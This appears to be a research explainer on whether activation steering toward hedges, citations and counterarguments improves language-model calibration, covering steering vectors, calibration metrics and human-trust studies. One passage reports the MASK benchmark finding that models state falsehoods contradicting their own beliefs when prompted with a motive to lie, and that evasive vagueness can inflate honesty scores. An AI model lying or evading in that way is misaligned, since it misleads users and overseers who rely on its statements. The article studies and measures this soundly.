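# Steering language models toward the signs of honesty: does calibration improve?

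## What is a steering vector, and what are the markers of honesty?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes as it processes text, without changing the model's training or the user's question. Depending on the vector, the model may become more cheerful, quicker to refuse a request, or more doubtful in tone. A more doubtful tone is appealing because language models often state false things confidently. A model that hedged more, named its sources or raised objections to its own answers would seem more honest, but whether it would be more honest depends on what "honest" means and what the vector changes.

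One factual question shows the difficulty. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. None gave the right title or the right year. The dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and dated it to 2002. Here is that wrong title again, first stated flatly and then in three versions made up for illustration:

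- **Flat:** The title is "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".
- **With a hedge:** I'm not certain, but I think the title is "Boosting, Online Algorithms…".
- **With a citation:** According to Carnegie Mellon's library catalogue, the title is "Boosting, Online Algorithms…".
- **With a counterargument:** One could object that this sounds more like a list of topics than a thesis, but the title is "Boosting, Online Algorithms…".

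The hedged, cited and argued versions sound more careful than the flat one, and they are just as wrong.

Markers of honesty are visible features of an answer that people read as signs of an honest speaker. The three that matter here are hedges, citations and counterarguments. A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses caution or indecision about a claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) gives roughly this definition for what linguists call an epistemic marker. A citation names a document or an authority as support, though the document may not exist or may not back the claim. A counterargument gives a reason against the answer.

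All three can be useful. A hedge helps a reader if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and a counterargument helps if it sometimes changes the model's answer. But nobody can tell from a single answer whether either condition holds.

### Activations, the residual stream and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

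Researchers usually steer a model by changing its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running total of a token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its result back in. The total has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering is mechanically easy because researchers can add a vector to the total just as a layer does, and every later layer then takes the altered total as input.

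The added vector is meaningful only if the model's concepts correspond to directions in this space of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the usual assumption that a feature such as sentiment or truthfulness has a direction, and that how far an activation lies along it gives the feature's strength. The classic example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun considers it almost certainly false that all features work this way, but finds plenty of evidence that some do, approximately. Directions can also overlap, so that changing one feature also changes another. For example, in the same kind of word vectors, "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "homemaker".

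A linear probe uses such directions to make predictions. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a prediction. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the last token of a question. Before the model had written any of its answer, these probes predicted how uncertain it would be. A successful probe shows that activations contain information that predicts the label, but that information may only correlate with the concept of interest. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on such correlates.

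### How researchers make a steering vector

The most common recipe needs only averages and a subtraction. Collect examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, run the model on both groups, and record the activation h at a chosen layer each time. Then:

v = (average of h over examples that show the behaviour) − (average of h over examples that do not)

While the model generates text, add the result at the same layer:

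h ← h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) instead averaged the activation differences over a dataset of pairs, and this "difference of means" has become the standard method.

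Steering strength needs careful tuning. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the strength, the behaviour typically became more visible, peaked, and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent. Because any change to the activations may affect the output, careful experiments also test random directions as a control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, compared its steering vectors with random vectors of the same size.

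*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other well-known ways to find a direction. Representation engineering takes the differences between paired examples and extracts the main axis along which those differences vary. Inference-time intervention trains a probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to separate true answers from false ones, and keeps the heads whose probes do best.

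Sparse autoencoders are a second source of directions, and they do not require contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature, decides what it seems to represent, and steers with it. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a test suite for steering image models, the evidence so far suggests that these features are often no cleaner than directions from linear probes, although in theory they should be. The labelling is also a weakness here, because a feature that is active on text full of "perhaps" and "it seems" could represent doubt or just those words.

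### Why the vector may carry a style instead of a competence

The subtraction picks up whatever differs between the two groups, including things that the researcher did not have in mind. Suppose that each activation is a sum of features, where feature k has direction f_k and strength s_k. Then the difference of means works out feature by feature:

v = Σ (average s_k in the first group − average s_k in the second) × f_k

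Features that are equally strong in both groups cancel, and every other feature enters the vector v in proportion to the difference between the groups. If the hedged answers in a dataset are also longer, or concern more obscure people, then v will also include length and obscurity. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that topic, writing style and length can enter the vector this way, and that some imbalance can remain even when researchers try to balance the dataset.

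The problem is more fundamental with the markers of honesty, because researchers sort the examples by how the answer sounds. To build their uncertainty vector, Ji and colleagues had a model answer trivia questions several times each and used a larger model to score how much doubt the answers expressed. They then took the questions with the highest and lowest average scores and subtracted one group's mean activations from the other's. If a question asks for the 29th largest city in England, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" raises its average doubt score and a plain "Bournemouth" lowers it, whether or not the answer is correct. As this sorting would suggest, adding the vector made answers sound more doubtful and subtracting it made them sound less so. Ji and colleagues note that their approach does not necessarily correct false answers.

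Such a vector may encode more than style. Models presumably hedge more on questions that are hard for them, so the same arithmetic could also leave some trace of "this is a hard question" in v. Adding v to every question would then raise that trace equally on easy and hard questions, which is not obviously an improvement.

Sorting answers by correctness does not reliably solve the problem either. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small model that had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It answered "follows" every time, so it was nearly perfect on one family of rules and scored zero on the other. They built a vector from its successes minus its failures. The vector raised accuracy to 100% on the rules the model had been failing, but cut it from 99.6% to 40.4% on the rules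 it had already mastered. The vector was simply pushing the label "contradiction", because success and failure had lined up almost perfectly with which label the model gave. Testing only the rules it had been failing would have made the vector appear to repair the model's reasoning.

However, steering can sometimes improve factual accuracy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steered the model Gemma-3 along a "truthful" direction from earlier work and improved its accuracy, although the model gave in to users' objections about as often as before. Bas and Novak conclude that steering amplifies dispositions well but supplies specific knowledge badly. In their comparison, an automated judge scored steering at 90.8 out of 100 for bringing out personality traits, slightly above a plain prompt's 87.9 with the same model. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie,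 steering scored 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. Steering may therefore be better at making a model sound doubtful, which looks more like a disposition, than at supplying a fact such as the title of a dissertation.

### Four things that "honest" can mean

Researchers have used the word "honesty" loosely. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, treat it as including truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the competing definitions to self-knowledge and the faithful expression of it. To judge steering, it helps to separate four properties, each defined by a comparison between two things.

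| Property | What it compares | The dissertation example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer and the facts | All four versions fail |
| Calibration | Confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right | One answer cannot settle it |
| Agreement with the internal uncertainty signal | The doubt a reader would take from the answer and the doubt measured inside the model | The flat version fails if the model gives a different title each time someone asks |
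| Agreement with belief | The statement and what the model believes | The flat version passes if the model gives this title whenever someone asks neutrally |

Accuracy and calibration measure how well the model matches the world, while the two kinds of agreement measure its consistency with itself. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes a similar distinction between world knowledge and model knowledge.

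A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers. It differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

An internal uncertainty signal is a measure of doubt taken from the model's token probabilities, from the spread of its repeated answers, or from its activations. Liu and Cohan measure the spread by sampling further answers to the same question and counting the share that do not contradict the original. Expressed uncertainty is the doubt a reader would take from the answer's wording or from a stated confidence figure. It often differs from the internal signal. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models without special instructions answered with nearly full decisiveness even when they were internally very uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express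 their Uncertainty* (2025) narrowed the gap through further training without reducing accuracy, so the agreement between the two can improve even if the model gets no more answers right. This agreement does not guarantee calibration, because a model that produces the same false title ten times in a row has a low internal uncertainty signal, and an unhedged answer would match that signal while being wrong.

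*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical definition of a language model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The benchmark then asks again with a prompt that gives the model a motive to lie, and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest in this sense (−0.60). *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) likewise counts a false answer as a failure of honesty when the model internally represents the right one.

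Steering can clearly affect this property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used honesty vectors on Llama 3.3 70B and raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75% and 81%, depending on the method. That is a real change in behaviour under pressure, but it doesn't show whether calibration improved, because a model that sincerely repeats a false belief passes the test. When Ren and colleagues score MASK, they also do not count an evasive answer as a lie, so a vector that only made a model vaguer could improve its score on their measure of how rarely it lies. They report the share of plainly honest answers separately, and vagueness would not raise that figure.

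More hedging does not necessarily make an answer more honest. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

When researchers steer a language model to hedge, cite sources or raise counterarguments more often, does its confidence match its accuracy better, and does it get better at identifying its own wrong answers? Or do people just trust the same answers more?

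## How can calibration error fall when a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Calibration error compares average confidence with average accuracy, so a model can reduce it by changing only its average confidence. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure would become calibrated if it always claimed to be 60% sure. A reader still couldn't tell which answers were wrong, because every answer would have the same stated confidence. A steering vector that makes every answer more doubtful could have this effect, which would improve some measures but not others.

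### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose Model A answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and states 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. Suppose steering then turns it into Model B, which gives the same answers but states 60% confidence every time. Model B's ECE is |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.

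Calibration researchers know this loophole well. *JUCAL* (2026) describes replacing a classifier's top probability on every item with its overall accuracy, an "absurd" change that brings ECE to zero but discards the classifier's information about individual items. A milder version can arise by accident. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can look deceptively low when a model's confidence collapses into a narrow range that happens to be near its average accuracy.

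Model B's perfect score also holds only for this mix of questions. On a harder set where it got 30% right, it would still state 60% confidence, and its ECE would be 0.30 again. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-8B, which they had trained with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

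### The Brier score

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33. Model B scores 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24. So the Brier score also improves, even though B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than A's does.

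A formula that Murphy published in 1973 shows where the improvement comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let p_k be one of the confidence values the model states, n_k the number of answers it gives with that confidence, o_k the share of those answers that are right, ō the share right overall, and N the number of answers. Then:

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − p_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)²
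- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high when answers given with different confidence have different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall (the base rate). For every model here that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the reliability term as the amount by which the Brier score would fall if each stated confidence were replaced with the success rate observed at that confidence. Model B is Model A after this replacement, so the whole drop from 0.33 to 0.24 is A's reliability term of 0.09. Resolution is zero in both. The uncertainty term is also the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Model B only equals that score, and a useful forecast has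 to beat it by the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

### AUROC, and a model that does know something

Model C also gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right. It states 85% confidence on 500 questions and gets 425 (85%) of them right. It states 35% confidence on the other 500 and gets 175 (35%) of them right. Its ECE is 0, like Model B's. But both success rates are 25 points from the overall 60%, so its resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.0625 = 0.1775.

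The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (1982), a radiology paper, showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a language model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that cannot discriminate scores 0.5, and one that discriminates perfectly scores 1.

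For Models A and B, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied on confidence. Model C has 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 425 × 325 = 138,125 of them, and 88,750 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (138,125 + 44,375) ÷ 240,000, or about 0.76.

| | Model A: always 90% | Model B: always 60% | Model C: 85% or 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 | 600 |
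| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.1775 |
| Reliability term | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Only Model C's confidence levels help a reader choose which answers to check. Someone with time to check 500 answers from A or B can only pick at random, and would find about 200 of the 400 errors. Checking the 500 answers to which C gave 35% confidence would find 325. C's confidence levels don't help find the other 75 errors, which are among the answers it gave 85%.

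AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. This makes it convenient for hedges, because a researcher can rank "certainly" above "probably" without deciding what percentage "probably" stands for. But a model that stated 2% confidence in every right answer and 1% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, even though its confidence in the right answers was far too low.

In real experiments, the two measures often rank methods differently. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compared ways of getting a confidence figure for answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One method, Thermometer, uses temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a number and so pulls the probabilities towards even odds. Thermometer had an average ECE of 0.06, almost the same as the 0.05 of Ni and colleagues' own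 trained method, but its AUROC was 0.59, against 0.84 for the trained method. Measuring how often the model's repeated answers agreed gave a worse ECE than Thermometer (0.16) but a better AUROC (0.74). Ni and colleagues explain that temperature scaling had lowered confidence uniformly, bringing it closer to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training can also lower calibration error on some questions without making a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics examples with well-chosen confidence figures, both ECE and AUROC improved on mathematics. On general reasoning questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, a decline that reporting only ECE would have hidden.

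Calibration error can also rise while a model's confidence becomes a better guide to which answers are right. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that writes by refining a whole passage over many steps. Over one representative run, its confidence became better at separating right tokens from wrong ones, but its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.415.

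### How far to trust a reported ECE

Another weakness of ECE is that the score depends on the number of bins, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out. In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on questions where it is right 95% of the time, and 95% on an equal number where it is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is misleading, because it is lower on the answers that are more likely to be right. Yet with two bins, split at 50%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%, so its ECE is 0. With ten bins, its ECE is 0.35.

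Narrow bins, by contrast, can overstate calibration error. When a bin holds few answers, its measured accuracy differs from the true rate by chance, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, these differences add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE systematically reported large errors for a perfectly calibrated model. Roughly, the expected ECE from chance alone is about 0.03 for a perfectly calibrated model that spreads 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins, and about 0.01 for one that puts them all in a single bin, as Model B does. On a modest test set, the comparison between Models B and C therefore slightly favours Model B, which always states the same number.

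*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for one common version of the measure, this bias fades when there are few bins relative to the number of answers. Other researchers avoid bins, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), which uses a version of ECE that smooths the data instead. The Brier score only partly avoids the problem, because Murphy's terms need bins once a model states many different values. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) tested this on 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true score of 0.19.

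A model can also have a low ECE even if a few of its answers are very confident but wrong. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that this can happen under any fixed set of bins. For example, if a model is 99% confident in ten of its 1,000 answers and all ten are wrong, those ten add less than 0.01 to its ECE.

None of these problems makes ECE worthless, but small differences in it mean little, and even a large drop leaves discrimination unmeasured.

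### Sensitivity and criterion

Sometimes a model gives no graded confidence and simply accepts or rejects an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of stimuli apart, suits this case. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies it by asking a model a question and then asking whether it knows the answer. The hit rate H is the share of its right answers for which it says yes. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of its wrong answers for which it says yes. Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures of discrimination and caution:

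d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures discrimination and is zero when the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion c measures how much evidence the model requires before it accepts an answer, and a positive c means a bias toward rejecting answers. The formulas assume that the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong ones follow normal curves with the same spread. They also fail at the extremes, such as when a model accepts every answer, because H and FA are then both 1 and z(1) is infinite.

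If we count Model C's 85% answers as yes and its 35% answers as no, H is 425/600 and FA is 75/400, which gives d′ ≈ 1.44 and c ≈ 0.17. If steering raised c by 0.5 and left d′ unchanged, the model would accept about 312 of its right answers instead of 425, and about 33 of its wrong ones instead of 75. Of the answers it accepted, 90% would be right, up from 85%. This improvement would come only from a stricter threshold for accepting answers, though it could be mistaken for better self-knowledge.

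A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that had to decide whether a request needed an external tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on requests that needed the tool and accuracy on those that did not) were 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many that did not need it.

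### What a uniform downward shift does

Uniform steering adds the same vector at the same strength on every question. In the simplest case, it would lower the model's stated confidence by the same amount on each one, which helps or harms calibration depending on where the model started. A drop of 30 points takes Model A from 90% to 60% and removes its calibration error. But if an underconfident model is right 80% of the time and states 60%, the same drop leaves it stating 30%, raising its ECE from 0.20 to 0.50 and its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.41. Dong and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point when they made models more willing to act. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant and fell in models that had been too willing.

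*Beyond ECE* notes that no adjustment that preserves the strict order of the confidence levels can change AUROC. Lowering both of Model C's confidence levels by 25 points, to 60% and 10%, raises its ECE to 0.25 and its Brier score to 0.24, matching Model B's, but leaves its AUROC at 0.76. A reader who noticed the bias could add the 25 points back and restore the original scores. No such correction would help with Model B, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

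Steering may not preserve the order, though. If it makes every answer open with "I'm not certain", Model C's two levels of confidence become one, and the AUROC for confidence judged from the wording is 0.5.

A shift in confidence that looks perfect overall can still be wrong on every kind of question. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence, and is right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of an equal number of hard ones. Lowering its confidence to 60% brings its overall ECE from 0.20 to 0. Its overconfidence on the hard questions shrinks from 50 points to 30, but its underconfidence on the easy ones grows from 10 points to 30, so the two cancel out in the overall ECE. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) avoids this kind of cancellation by computing calibration separately for each held-out set of images before averaging, because the sets differ in how common the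 disease is.

### Is a correct average worth anything?

Model B's improvement is still useful to someone deciding whether to use the model at all, because its average confidence is correct. Suppose each right answer saves a firm £10 and each wrong one costs it £20, so that the model pays for itself only if more than two thirds of its answers are right. If the firm trusted Model A's 90%, it would expect to gain £7 a question but would actually lose £2 a question, or £2,000 over the 1,000 questions. If it relied on Model B's 60%, it would decide not to use the model and avoid that loss, so even a purely uniform change in confidence can have a real benefit.

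Forecasters assess the match between average forecast and average outcome separately. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes Yates's version of the Brier score decomposition, which has its own term for the gap between the two averages, "calibration-in-the-large".

Discrimination is worth more to this firm. With Model C it could use only the 85% answers, gaining 425 × £10 − 75 × £20 = £2,750. A correct average can help the firm avoid a bad purchase, but it doesn't show which answers to use. The firm could also estimate that average itself by marking a sample of answers, without asking the model for its confidence.

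### Abstention raises accuracy and costs right answers

Ignoring Model C's 35% answers amounts to letting it abstain on those questions. It then answers only 500 questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 85%, but its number of right answers falls from 600 to 425. Model B has no basis for choosing which questions to skip. If it skipped half at random, it would still be right 60% of the time, with only 300 right answers.

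Researchers report both coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, because either figure alone can mislead. A model that declined 999 questions and got the last one right would have an accuracy of 100%. For Model C with abstention, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 15%. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. At the firm's prices, abstaining on the 35% answers avoids a loss of £4,750. If a wrong answer cost only £1, the same abstention would give up a gain of £1,425.

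Letting a model abstain can greatly reduce the number of right answers it gives. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested GPT-5.4-nano on logical deduction problems. Without the option to abstain, the model got 61.9% right. With the option, it abstained on 69.4% of the problems that had an answer, so it answered at most 30.6% of them correctly.

How much accuracy a model gains by abstaining depends on discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared this gain across models when each kept only the half of its answers it was most confident in. Models whose confidence was more informative about whether they were right gained more accuracy (rank correlation 0.80).

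A stricter criterion usually lowers selective risk by reducing coverage, so a method that improves both is more impressive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a trained selector for Qwen3-14B answered more trivia questions than a calibrated confidence filter did, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. The paper does not treat this as evidence that the selector would abstain reliably on other datasets.

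## Which signals make people believe an answer, and do they help people spot errors?

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion applies to readers as well as to models. A hedge or a citation may change people's criterion, meaning how readily they accept any answer, or it may increase their sensitivity, meaning how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can separate these effects only if they show people both right and wrong answers and report how often people accept each, but in many experiments on trust they do neither.

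### Confident speakers

People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that each of a series of stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Stone said that people credit a more confident adviser with more knowledge and more correct judgments, "even when that is not the case".

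Confidence can backfire when people learn about a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that people judging a mock trial at first found a confident witness more credible. But when a detail turned out to be wrong, a witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility than one who had been unsure. The two results may differ because Tenney's participants had an easier task. They compared one error with one statement of confidence, whereas judging the advisers' calibration meant comparing many forecasts with many results. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question often never learns the right answer, so they cannot make the comparison.

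### Objections, answered and unanswered

Persuasion research has compared one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also raise an objection. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) both found that two-sided messages were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted the objection. Those that only mentioned the objection were generally somewhat less persuasive, although O'Keefe found an exception for advertising.

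The dissertation answer with a counterargument mentions an objection, that the title sounds like a list of topics, but doesn't refute it. If the model had refuted it by adding that many computer science theses have titles like that, readers would probably have found the wrong title slightly more convincing. Persuasion experiments of this kind measure whether people agree, often on matters of opinion, so they don't show whether a counterargument helps people notice a false answer.

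Contradictions in an explanation may help people spot a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may also have been easier. Still, the population figures gave readers a specific reason to reject that answer, which a generic objection that fits any answer would not.

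### Citations raise trust, and good sources can expose errors

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw relevant citations from a web search for the answer, while others saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant.

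Ding and colleagues also report that random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker. In their regression, citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27. The net gain is about 0.13 points, and the first two figures each have a standard error of about 0.09, so random citations may have had no effect. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral provide stronger evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample, they found that even wrong or invented links and citations raised trust in AI search results.

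Participants in Ding and colleagues' study could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They put less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues' interpretation is that people may check answers they already doubt, so this result does not show that checking lowered their trust. Checking a random citation also did not measurably lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

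Kim and colleagues tested whether citations help people notice errors, which the previous two experiments did not. They had Theta answer half of the questions correctly and varied whether its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows the share of answers that people agreed with.

| What accompanied Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
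|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided, so when Theta answered without an explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree whether or not Theta was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. The reduction was smaller when Theta also gave an explanation, as chatbots usually do.

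These sources were all real and relevant, and they tended to contain accurate information. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful in other ways. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people agreed with 68.2% of the wrong answers that came with sources. They were also more confident in their own final answers when Theta gave a wrong answer with sources (5.43 out of 7) than when it gave a wrong answer alone (4.92).

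A citation therefore seems to make an answer look more credible just by being there, and its content can also reveal a mistake to anyone who reads it. An invented citation can only add credibility, unless a reader tries to look it up. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links might make people rely on a model more. Which effect matters more depends on how often a model's citations support its claims.

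In ordinary use, models often cite a source without linking to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 answers that users had replied to in real conversations. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The true gap may be smaller, because saved conversations can lose links that users saw at the time. The invented line "According to Carnegie Mellon's library catalogue" also names a source without a link, and a steering vector that produced more such phrases would give readers nothing new to check.

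### Do expressions of uncertainty help?

In an early experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. UC Irvine (2025) announced a study suggesting that adding uncertainty phrasing to answers could help people better judge how accurate the answers are.

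Experiments on highlighting uncertain text have given mixed results. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, colour-coded highlighting helped people detect a model's errors and improved their decisions. But Li and Aral found that highlighting made people less willing to trust and share AI search results, whether it indicated high or low confidence. This would fit a change in criterion, where people become warier of everything.

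*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A fourth saw individual words shaded by the model's token probabilities. Everyone could follow the model's links or search the web before deciding.

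Shading the words to show the model's uncertainty raised people's overall agreement with it from 67.4%, without uncertainty information, to 73.0%. Agreement rose on both right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading apparently made the model more convincing in general. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any of the displays changed how much agreement depended on whether the model was right.

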